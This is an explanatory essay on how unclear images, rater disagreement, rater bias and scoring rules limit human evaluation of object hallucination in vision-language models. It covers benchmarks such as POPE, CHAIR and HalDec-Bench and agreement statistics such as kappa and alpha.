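# How unclear images and rater uncertainty limit human evaluation of what AI models say about pictures

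## How do people check what a model says about an image?

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text about it. It joins a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a language model, which writes the answer. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training in three steps. Developers train the two components separately, align them on pairs of images and captions, and then tune the combined model on instructions about images so that it can caption a picture or answer a question about it.

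These models sometimes describe things that are not there. Researchers call this hallucination, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Suppose someone gives a model a blurred photo of a street, and the model writes that a bicycle stands behind a fence. If the photo plainly shows only a rubbish bin there, it contradicts the claim. If it shows a dark smear with something roundish at the bottom, it neither confirms the bicycle nor rules it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls the first case "intrinsic" hallucination, where objects are wrong or definitely absent, and the second "extrinsic", where nobody can verify from the image whether the objects exist.

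Some evaluators count both. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support. They tell raters (the people who judge the outputs) that a model hallucinates if it places a generic tropical beach in Thailand, but not if it places a street in Paris when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. By this definition, the bicycle in the smear is a hallucination even if a bicycle really stood there. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, use the term "object hallucination" only when the right answer is "none" or "nobody" and the model names something anyway. They call other wrong answers incorrectness. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ because the papers define hallucination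 differently.

### Three jobs for human judgement

People enter the process at different points, and a doubtful judgement does different damage at each.

Often they label the images before any model sees them. Many tests borrow their labels from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 everyday photos that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, paid crowd workers to annotate. Eight workers looked at each image and marked the kinds of object they saw, and a kind counted as present if even one worker marked it. Lin and colleagues chose this rule to miss as few objects as possible, and relied on later stages to remove false finds. In those stages, more workers marked every instance of the object, and the worker assigned to trace its outline could report that there was nothing to trace. If seven workers see nothing behind the fence in the blurred street and the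 eighth marks a bicycle, the bicycle goes on to the later stages. If it survives them, the label is simply "yes", with no record that seven workers saw nothing. Evaluators then treat that label as the ground truth, the correct answer against which they score every model they test, though it may differ from what was really in the street.

People also grade outputs directly. For their dataset SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues recruited about a dozen raters in each of four languages and had three of them read each answer next to its image. The raters highlighted the shortest piece of text that would have to change to make the answer right, then labeled the mistake as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a miscount, or something else. In the street example, a rater who thinks there is no bicycle highlights "bicycle" but not "fence". A mistaken grade here affects only one output, but every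 new model needs new grading, which is slow and expensive.

Because of that expense, many evaluators use an automatic grader, a model that judges outputs in place of people. They then have to check the grader itself, usually against human labels. Mickus and colleagues tested one by having it label each answer and accepting the label if at least one of the three raters had chosen it. This rule is generous because, when the raters disagree, the grader can match any of them and be counted as right.

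### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

The simplest test asks about one object at a time. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in 2023. They took 500 COCO images, each with several labelled objects, and wrote six questions per image from one template: "Is there a [object] in the image?" Three questions name objects that the COCO labels list, so the correct answer is "yes". The other three name objects that the labels do not list, and for these the correct answer is "no". Li and colleagues picked the absent objects in three ways:

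- **Random:** any three objects without a label in that image.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent objects in the whole collection that have no label in that image.
- **Adversarial:** the three unlabelled objects that most often appear alongside the things that are in the image.

Each method gives a set of 3,000 questions, half "yes" and half "no". Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the three sets share their images and "yes" questions and differ only in the objects that are supposed to be missing. The adversarial set is the hardest, because a model that has learned that bicycles often appear with cars and pedestrians will tend to report a bicycle whenever it sees the other two. This set also depends most on accurate labels, because a bicycle that the COCO workers overlooked in a busy street is the kind of object this method selects for a "no" question.

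Researchers still use POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports results on it and adds a similar set of 9,000 questions built from Pascal VOC, an older photo collection with labels for 20 kinds of object.

Yes/no questions leave out most of what people use these models for, though. Someone who asks for a description gets several sentences, and the mistakes can be anywhere in them. Evaluators can have raters mark the bad sentences or phrases, as in SHEEP, or they can compare the text with existing labels by program. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, did the latter with a metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Their program picks out the words in a caption that refer to any of 80 COCO objects, using a list of synonyms ("player"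 becomes "person"), and looks each object up in the image's labels and in captions that people had written for it. Two numbers come out:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

One caption reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photo has no bench. The caption mentions three objects on the list and one is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33. Its only sentence contains an error, so CHAIRs is 1.

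CHAIR is limited by its fixed list of objects. In the street example, it checks the bicycle but skips the fence, which is not among the 80 objects. Matching words to labels can fail even for listed objects. COCO has a label for "dining table", but people also say "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which is why Rohrbach and colleagues added the human captions. Li and colleagues found that the score can also change with the wording of the request. When they changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the CHAIRi of LLaVA, a 2023 model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Researchers still use the metric, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to models asked for a detailed description.

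### Counting right and wrong answers

Each answer in a yes/no test falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a "yes" about an object that is labeled as present in the image. A false positive is a "yes" about an object that is not labeled as present, which on POPE is a hallucination. A false negative is a "no" about a labeled object, and a true negative is a "no" about an unlabeled one.

Take 20 street photos, ten with a labelled bicycle and ten without. A model says "yes" to nine of the first ten and to three of the others, which makes nine true positives, three false positives, one false negative and seven true negatives. Three summary figures follow:

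- **Precision**, the share of "yes" answers that are right: 9 ÷ 12 = 75%.
- **Recall**, the share of labelled bicycles that the model reports: 9 ÷ 10 = 90%.
- **F1**, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): about 82%.

Neuhaus and Hein tested two open-weight models from the 2024–25 generation on the adversarial questions with the original labels, and the results show how the figures trade off against each other.

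| | Ovis2-8B | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,290 | 1,439 |
| False positives | 132 | 506 |
| False negatives | 210 | 61 |
| True negatives | 1,368 | 994 |
| Precision | 90.7% | 74.0% |
| Recall | 86.0% | 95.9% |
| F1 | 88.3% | 83.5% |

The second model misses far fewer objects than the first but invents almost four times as many. The first model has a higher F1 score, but someone who mainly cares about missed objects could reasonably prefer the second.

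F1 scores also need to be compared with a baseline. A model that answers "yes" to every POPE question has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7% whatever the pictures show. In 2023 MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial sets. The baseline also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for their test. They found that LLaVA's F1 ranged only from 66.7% to 68.7% across four wordings of the question, and took this as a sign that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main results, and its F1 would stay close to 66.7% under any wording as long as it kept doing so. A model with more balanced answers would have provided a better test of stability.

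### Measuring whether raters agree

All of these figures depend on the labels being correct. To check how reliable the labels are, researchers usually have several people judge the same items and see how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Artstein gives the example of a text of about 19,000 words and symbols in which two annotators each mark 200 as instances of something rare. Even if they mark entirely different ones, they agree on 98% of the text.

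Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each check 100 blurred street photos and report a bicycle in 20. Both say "yes" to 12 of the photos and both say "no" to 72, so they agree on 84%. Two people who said "yes" at random a fifth of the time would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For Artstein's annotators, kappa is just below zero. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* repeats a common rule of thumb that 0.6 or more is substantial agreement, with the warning that kappa depends on how common the "yes" answers are.

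Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, and gaps in the data too. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three raters check four photos for a bicycle. All three see one in the first photo, none see one in the second or third, and two of the three see one in the fourth. Each photo gives three pairs of raters, and two of the twelve pairs disagree, or 17%. The raters gave five "yes" and seven "no" answers. Two of those answers drawn at random would differ 53% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.69.

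Real raters often do worse than that. Mickus and colleagues measured only whether raters agreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination, using a variant of alpha that fixes chance disagreement at one half. Alpha was 0.41 on randomly chosen answers from five recent models and 0.57 on answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. An alpha of 0.41 implies that about three in ten pairs of raters disagreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

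Raters may disagree because they were careless, because they read the instructions differently, or because the image doesn't settle the question, and a low agreement score doesn't show which. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, as when three people all mistake the same smear for a bicycle.

### What a recorded error may be

If the street photo is labelled as having no bicycle and the model says there is one, the test records a false positive, regardless of what a reviewer would find on closer inspection. The reviewer might find a pram behind the fence, in which case the model made a real error. The reviewer might instead make out a wheel and handlebars that the original workers missed, in which case the model was right and the fault is a label error. Or the reviewer might enlarge the smear, look at it for a long time and still not know. This is an undecided case, where raters cannot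 say, or cannot agree, whether a claim about an image is right.

Earlier research made this distinction for image classifiers, older programs that pick a category name for a picture instead of writing about it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) showed raters predictions that counted as wrong on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. The raters compared them with the supposedly correct labels, shown with example images, and sorted them into clear mistakes, non-mistakes and undecidable cases. Even the best classifiers had a non-negligible number of undecidable cases, many of which involved closely related categories that only an expert can tell apart.

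In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewed all 676 mistakes that one strong classifier had apparently made on 20,000 ImageNet photos, and discussed the new cases on which they disagreed. They removed 298 from the list and kept 378 as mistakes. They thought most people would find about 40% of those they kept obviously wrong. Correcting the labels raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

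Vasudevan and colleagues count all 298 predictions as correct when they say that the classifier was right in 44% of its supposed mistakes. But they also say that the 298 include predictions the panel found unclear, and the total does not show how many. The panel did not establish whether those predictions were right or wrong, so 44% is an upper limit on the share that were right.

Both studies reviewed only answers marked wrong. If the label had been "bicycle", the model's answer about the smear would have counted as correct and nobody would have reviewed it. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this problem for POPE by relabelling all 500 images, with "ambiguous" as a third option beside "yes" and "no".

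## Why can a careful rater be unable to tell whether something is in a picture?

An "ambiguous" label records that a rater could not decide, but not why. The reason matters because it determines what the evaluator needs, which may be a better photo, a clearer definition, information from outside the picture, or just another person to look.

The smear behind the fence is a case of missing visual evidence. The camera did not record enough detail to separate a bicycle from a pram, and looking longer will not recover it. Evidence can also be missing because the photo is dark or badly cropped, a finger covered the lens, or the object is so distant that it covers only a few pixels. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, gives examples from a photo of a picnic. He cannot tell whether one woman is wearing lipstick (too fine a detail), whether another is barefoot (something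 hides her feet), or what kind of tree stands in the corner (the frame shows only the trunk). Another photo, taken closer or from the other side, could answer all of these questions. Adding raters would not help, because if 60 out of 100 people say that the smear is a bicycle, the evaluator has mostly learned how people guess about smears.

Sometimes the photo is clear but the category is vague. Suppose a teddy bear is on a bed and the question is "Is there a bear in the image?" COCO treats "bear" and "teddy bear" as separate categories, so the answer according to its labels is "no", but a rater who doesn't know this could reasonably say "yes". The evaluator can fix this with a rule, such as "toys don't count". Extra raters would only show how people split over the word, although that helps find the categories that need a rule.

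Other claims can't be checked from an image alone. Sand and palm trees fit many beaches, and even a sharper copy of the photo would not show which one this is. A picture of a picnic can't show whether a woman has perfect pitch or what people are talking about, to use Davis's examples. Someone who was there could answer, or the camera's location record could identify the beach. Without such information, the evaluator needs a policy for unsupported claims. Under the policy of Mickus and colleagues, placing a generic beach "in Thailand" counts as a hallucination.

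The boundary depends partly on who is looking, since a botanist might name the tree from its trunk. Davis therefore suggests "I don't think it's possible to tell" for hopeless questions and "I can't judge" for those that someone else might be able to answer. An evaluator who gets "I can't judge" has a reason to look for an expert.

Finally, raters' attention lapses, and they miss things in plain view. Adding raters helps most with this kind of error. If each rater independently overlooks a visible bicycle one time in five, a majority of five raters will overlook it only about 6% of the time.

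Repeated looking can find many objects that earlier labellers missed. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four photo collections, including 5,000 COCO images. Over three rounds, workers saw the marks that earlier workers had left and added whatever was missing. At least 11 people then judged each marked object and could answer "can't solve". The number of labelled objects in the COCO images rose from 36,781 to 51,487, partly because the new workers marked objects one by one where the old labels had only a group. Experts checked samples and found that the new labels had roughly halved the share of missing objects in both COCO and Pascal VOC.

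Penquitt and colleagues count 16,219 objects as missing from the original COCO labels. Only 2,685 of them were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class label with at least 80% support. Most of the missing objects were therefore small or hard to classify, and it is hard to say whether workers overlooked them in a hurry or looked straight at them and failed to recognise them.

### Which causes are common?

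Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, studied 44,955 questions about images to which ten people had given differing answers. They asked five other workers to pick the reasons for the differences from a list, and counted a reason if at least two workers picked it. Ambiguity was a reason for 81% of the questions, often because someone had asked "What is this?" about a photo of several objects. Synonyms and differing levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") were each a reason for about 70%, and careless answers for only about 1%. Most questions had several reasons, typically three.

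These shares do not apply directly to yes/no tests, where nobody has to choose between "round" and "circular". I also expect the 1% to understate lapses, because the workers had to infer the reasons from the answers, and someone who overlooks an object may type the same thing as someone who can't make it out.

### How often do photos defeat sighted people?

VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011, let blind people photograph something and ask a question about it aloud. They could not check their photos, so many are blurred, dark or badly aimed. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 31,173 of these questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers. The workers could type a short phrase, or reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to answer the question, for example all black or too blurry. They could also reply "unanswerable" if the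 answer could not be found in that image, as with a question about who a letter was for.

At least two of the ten workers replied "unsuitable image" for 28% of the images. At least half of them gave a special reply for 28.63% of the questions. These similar figures count different replies and require different numbers of votes.

Agreement on the answers was moderate. For 73% of the questions, at least four of the ten workers gave the same answer word for word. For another 25%, only two or three workers gave the most common answer. Exact matching somewhat understates agreement because it counts synonyms as different answers.

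In a follow-up, *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), five workers described each of 39,181 images from the app. Workers who could not make out the content could press a button that inserted a standard sentence saying the image quality was too poor.

| Workers who pressed the button | Share of images | Share with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | 100% |
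| 1 | 16.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

At least one worker gave up on nearly a third of the images, but all five gave up on only 2.2%. Pairs of workers agreed on whether to press the button 86% of the time, but they would have agreed 78% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the shares in the table, is only about 0.38.

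The share of photos counted as "unrecognisable" depends heavily on how many votes an evaluator requires. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) required two votes, which gives 14.8%. A majority rule would give 9% for the same images.

Chiu and colleagues also asked what was wrong with each photo. Bad framing (56%) and blur (41%) were the most common flaws. Bad lighting and obstructions were rarer but more likely to make a photo unrecognisable, which happened in just over 40% of the photos with either flaw.

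A poor photo can still be good enough for an easy question. Workers could answer about four in ten of the questions that came with an unrecognisable photo, perhaps because it takes less detail to see whether the sun is out than to write a caption. Only 30% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photo. In the other 70%, the photo was recognisable, but the photographer needed to point the camera somewhere else.

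Photos taken by blind people are an extreme case of poor image quality. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that low image quality contributed to differing answers for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions, which are about such photos, but for only 2.6% of those in a dataset built on COCO photos. In tests that use COCO, small and hidden objects cause more trouble than poor image quality.

### Equally sharp eyes, different answers

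When one worker presses the button and another writes a caption, the second may have better eyesight or may just be more willing to guess. Signal detection theory separates the ability to see from the willingness to guess.

Suppose we could score how much a doubtful patch in a blurred photo looks like a bicycle to a rater each time they look. Photos with a bicycle would get higher scores on average, but the scores would vary because some bicycles are fainter than others and perception fluctuates. The scores for photos with and without a bicycle would therefore form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, written d′. A rater with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two groups of photos apart.

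The rater still has to turn the impression into an answer, and does so by saying "yes" whenever it passes some decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more real bicycles, but also lets in more bins and prams. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

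The hit rate is the rater's recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of photos without a bicycle for which the rater says "yes". The function z converts a share to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The threshold measure c is positive for a rater who is reluctant to say "yes" and negative for one who says it readily.

Now let Ana and Ben each judge 200 blurred photos, of which 100 contain a bicycle.

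| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 | 89 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 100 | 40 | 11 |
| "Yes" answers, out of 200 | 129 | 71 |
| Correct answers, out of 200 | 149 | 149 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| c | −0.49 | +0.49 |

For Ana, z(0.89) is 1.23 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Her d′ is 1.23 + 0.25 = 1.48, and her c is −(1.23 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = −0.49. Ben has the same sensitivity and gets as many photos right, but Ana says "yes" almost twice as often. Even if every photo made the same impression on both of them, they would disagree on the 58 photos that fall between their thresholds.

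If a model claimed that each of the 200 photos contained a bicycle, Ana would mark 71 of the claims as hallucinations and Ben would mark 129, while the true number is 100.

Adding raters averages out the fluctuations in each person's perception. It also averages out differences between thresholds, as long as some raters are like Ana and others like Ben. It doesn't reduce the blur, which is the same for everyone, or correct a threshold that all the raters share because they read the same instructions. Evaluators also need to know what is really in each picture to calculate d′ and c. They can know this if they blur clear photos themselves, but not if the picture shows a smear that nobody can identify.

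### Rare targets

How often a target appears can shift a rater's threshold during the work. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

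Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks ranging from finding a letter among other letters to screening baggage and reading medical images. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say "yes", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

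Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. But a rater judging new model outputs usually gets no such feedback, and there may be no answer key to provide it.

Without feedback, the effect can disappear. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed data from 803 users of an image-labelling app who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of each set of 80 images. With feedback, people were more reluctant to report a melanoma in the sets where it was rarer. Without feedback, the measure of this reluctance, c, barely differed between the two kinds of set (0.34 and 0.31). But after a low-prevalence set with feedback, people were also more reluctant in the next set, whether or not it gave feedback. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern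 when novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells, although the professionals' thresholds moved less.

There is some evidence of a shift in the other direction. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged, without feedback, whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. This effect is less consistent than the low-prevalence effect, and it seems to occur only when a category has no clear standard. "Bear" and "hallucination" might both be such categories.

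None of these experiments asked people to check a sentence against a photo, so applying them to model evaluation is an extrapolation. If it holds, mistakes are the rare target for raters who read mostly accurate captions. Practice on such captions with immediate feedback could then make raters reluctant to mark mistakes later.

A second person does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier series of experiments, having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did improve detection, but they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

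### Seeing the model's answer first

Raters usually read a model's caption before deciding what the photo shows. Research on image labelling suggests that this affects their judgment, especially when the image is unclear.

*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels people chose with and without seeing a proposed label first. On all four image collections, people chose the proposed label more often when they could see it. The increase was about 5 percentage points for small everyday photos, 5 and 6 points for two other collections, and 12 points (from 73% to 85%) for MiceBone, a biomedical collection.

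These averages hide larger effects on doubtful images. Schmarje and colleagues found that the chance of accepting a proposal rises almost in a straight line with the share of people who would have chosen that label anyway:

chance of accepting = δ + (0.99 − δ) × share who would choose it unprompted

δ is the chance that someone accepts a proposed label that nobody would have chosen unprompted. It was about 0.10 for the everyday photos and 0.36 for MiceBone. If 20% of people would choose a MiceBone label by themselves, about 49% would accept it when it was proposed (0.36 + 0.63 × 0.2). Proposing a label that 90% would choose anyway would raise its share only to about 93%. Schmarje and colleagues also say that people accept less likely proposals when image quality is lower.

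Penquitt and colleagues saw the same kind of bias clearly in Pascal VOC and in the kitchen objects in COCO, but weakly or not at all in KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. They think the bias depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the categories are.

A higher acceptance rate is sometimes good, since a proposal may draw someone's attention to a real object they had overlooked. To tell whether it did, researchers need to know what the same person thought before seeing the proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, does this. It defines anchoring as a shift from a person's unaided estimate towards the AI's prediction, and counts automation bias when a person's unaided estimate was right but their answer is wrong after they see a wrong prediction.

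*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people handle wrong suggestions, though with tables of company emissions instead of photos. The 2,784 participants checked values that they believed an AI had extracted. They accepted more wrong values when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Bonus payments made no consistent difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. In caption grading, too, reporting an error often takes more work than accepting an answer. SHEEP raters, for example, have to highlight and classify any mistake, but can pass a good answer as it is.

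For ordinary labelling, evaluators can leave proposals out. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) recommends this when bias would be a problem, unless proposals make the work about three times faster. At that speed, evaluators can use the time saved to collect enough extra labels to correct the bias. Grading is harder to change because raters have to judge the model's claim, although evaluators can sometimes hide it until the rater has looked at the picture.

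Agreement scores are a poor way to detect this problem. Beck and colleagues point out that people who all see the same suggestion may agree because of it. If five raters read "a bicycle stands behind the fence" and then look at the smear, alpha could rise while the labels get worse.

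## What do evaluators do with the cases raters cannot decide?

Even if nobody sees the caption too early, some raters will look at the smear and be unable to decide. The evaluator still has to record something for those cases in the results.

Suppose a model writes "A bicycle stands behind the fence" and five raters check the sentence against the photo. Two think it is right, one thinks it is wrong and two can't tell. Whether the sentence counts as correct depends on the evaluator's rule for combining these answers.

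| Rule | Result for the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Demand a yes or no and take the majority | Right by three votes to two, if the undecided raters guess and split |
| Offer "unsure" and drop undecided cases | None, because the claim leaves the test |
| Offer "unsure" and count it as an error | A hallucination |
| Offer "unsure" and count it as no error | Not a hallucination |
| Adjudicate (settle the matter by discussion or with a further rater) | Whatever the adjudicator or the group decides |
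| Keep "unsure" as a result | Undecided |

The choice also affects which models do well. A bold model names the bicycle, while a cautious one describes the fence and stops there.

### Demanding a yes or no

Under forced choice, raters must pick an answer even when they are unsure. For *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian test of text-only models, three raters flagged each item as hallucinated or factual. An item stayed in the test only if at least two of them called it hallucinated, which removed 171 of 4,000 question-answering items and 83 of 4,000 summaries. Three votes between two options always produce a majority, so this rule removed the items that most raters thought factual. It did not single out doubtful cases, and items with a two-to-one vote for "hallucinated" stayed in.

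Majority votes on images hide disagreement among raters in the same way. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 raters checked 600 AI-generated images against statements about what each image should show, with three raters per image. The majority answer became the reference label, whether the vote was split or unanimous. All three raters agreed on 84.9% of the statements, but on only 70.2% of those containing a negation.

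As Neuhaus and Hein explain, POPE's "no" labels rest on the assumption that COCO workers checked every photo for all 80 kinds of object. The labels don't come from a vote on the question itself.

Researchers sometimes want two clear categories for comparison. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), a test with photos from the Middle East and North Africa, requires models to call each statement true or false, so that researchers can check whether a model that accepts a true statement also accepts similar false ones. The researchers concede that this format misses "graded uncertainty or partial visual support".

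Forced choice has other advantages when people do the judging. Every model is scored on the same complete set of questions, and raters can't use "unsure" to skip the slow ones. Guesses can also carry information. Ana and Ben, for example, did much better than chance on their blurred photos. With an "unsure" button, raters can also disagree about when to press it, as happened with the VizWiz captions.

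An evaluator who makes raters choose an answer for a smear behind a fence assumes that their guesses lean towards the truth. They may if a faint wheel is visible. If nothing is visible, raters guess whatever usually stands behind fences, and a model that has learned the same associations from millions of photos will tend to give the same answer. Forced choice then favours models that guess as people do, whether those models are bold or cautious. Publishing the votes helps only partly, because readers can see whether five raters split three to two or all agreed, but not how many of them were guessing.

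### Dropping the doubtful cases

Evaluators can avoid scoring guesses by letting raters say they don't know and then leaving those cases out. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalDec-Bench*, a large test of whether models can spot mistakes in captions. They collected captions from ten vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025, and added pictures that five image generators made from written prompts. Raters compared each sentence with its picture and labelled it "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". "Unknown" was for sentences that nobody could check, because the object was too small to recognise or the sentence described something invisible, such as a smell or the wind.

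Saito and colleagues introduced this label to keep unreliable cases out of the scores. They point out that a caption may look hallucinated to one person and not to another, and that it is hard to get everyone to agree on a criterion.

Their procedure had several steps:

1. Five raters labelled 100 trial images. The researchers reviewed all of this work and gave no more to raters who fell short.
2. Each trusted rater then labelled between 1,000 and 2,000 images. The researchers checked every batch of about 200 and sent back poor ones.
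3. The researchers combined the raters' votes over several rounds, giving trusted raters more weight.
4. If one trusted rater or any two raters had marked a sentence "incorrect", the researchers reviewed it themselves, because they consider hallucinations harder to label reliably than correct sentences.
5. Finally, the researchers settled all the ambiguous cases.

Saito and colleagues added two of the ten captioning models for a side analysis. The labelling was simpler for these two, with one rater labelling the captions from 500 images.

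The result is about 104,300 scored sentences, of which 87,500 are correct and 16,800 incorrect. Saito and colleagues do not say how many "unknown" sentences they excluded. The number can't be calculated from their tables, which count only the scored sentences, and the *HalDec-Bench* project page doesn't give it either. It is also unclear how many ambiguous cases became "correct" or "incorrect" in the last step and how many stayed "unknown".

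To check quality, the researchers reviewed 539 labelled sentences and judged 97% of the labels correct. This is reassuring about ordinary sentences but is weaker evidence about difficult ones, because the people who checked the labels had also settled the ambiguous cases.

Dropping the sentences that raters could not decide suits the main purpose of *HalDec-Bench*, which is to test whether a model can find mistakes in captions. It would be odd to mark a model wrong for disagreeing with a rater's guess about a blurry shape. But Saito and colleagues also report how often each captioning model makes mistakes, and the exclusion is harder to defend for that purpose. Among the sentences that people could check, they found errors in 6.5% of those from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 26.6% of those from ShareGPT's captioner, a 2023 model. If a model often names objects in areas too blurry for raters to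 check, those claims are not counted, and it scores no worse than a cautious model that leaves them out.

An evaluator who drops a case assumes either that it doesn't matter or that the model would do about as well on it as on the rest. The second assumption is doubtful, because whatever makes an object hard for people to recognise may also make it hard for a model. If the evaluator doesn't publish the number of dropped cases, readers can't tell whether it was one in a hundred or one in five.

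### Removing questions from an existing test

Evaluators can also drop cases from a test that others have built. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) revised POPE as POPE-R and filtered out questions that they found too difficult even for people. One asks about a dining table, but the table in the photo has only a bag on it and no food. Another photo shows a cat lying on something that may or may not be a bed.

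At the same time, Lin, Niu and colleagues corrected labels they considered wrong, such as a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. On the version of the test with randomly chosen absent objects, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 85.8% to 91.2%. Part of this gain comes from crediting answers that were already right, and part may come from removing hard questions. The researchers do not say how many questions they removed or labels they changed.

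The share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It is 50% in POPE and about 42% in POPE-R, with all six published sets of scores for POPE-R giving the same result. If POPE-R still has 3,000 questions, changing 240 labels from "yes" to "no" would explain the drop. Removing about 410 "yes" questions without changing any labels would explain it equally well. However, the published tables also show exactly the same rate of "yes" answers on both versions of the test for every model and method, which would be unlikely if many questions had been removed.

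Correcting the bicycle question affects the scores very differently from filtering it out. If a reviewer makes out handlebars and changes the label to "yes", the bold model gains a point and the cautious one loses one. If the reviewer can't make out anything and removes the question, neither model gets a point for it.

Lin, Niu and colleagues also set some questions aside for POPE-C, a separate test of creativity. Its photos don't show the object in question, but people can infer that it is there. In one, a girl is playing with a Wii remote, which suggests that there is a TV in the room. A model that answers "yes" to the TV question gets credit for creativity. By the same reasoning, if a cycle helmet hung on the fence, the bold model's bicycle might earn credit instead of being counted as a hallucination.

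### Counting doubt as an error

A stricter evaluator may hold that a model shouldn't claim what nobody can check. Mickus and colleagues roughly agree, telling raters that an answer is at fault if it is "more specific than it should be" for the image. Under their rule, a sentence about the smell of coffee in a café would generally count as a hallucination, whereas Saito and colleagues would drop it.

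M-HalDetect, an early dataset for vision-language models, shows how the strict rule can work in practice. Gunjal, Yin and Bas first released it in 2023 and describe it in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024). InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, wrote the dataset's 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 COCO photos. Ten raters marked parts of sentences as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "analysis", with "analysis" covering interpretation that goes beyond what the image shows. They could choose "unsure" only as a last resort.

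Gunjal and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores descriptions so that developers can select or train for better ones. One version needed a single label per sentence, so they labeled a sentence "inaccurate" if any part of it was inaccurate or "unsure". They explain that whole sentences are easier to work with than fragments, but they give no reason for treating "unsure" as "inaccurate".

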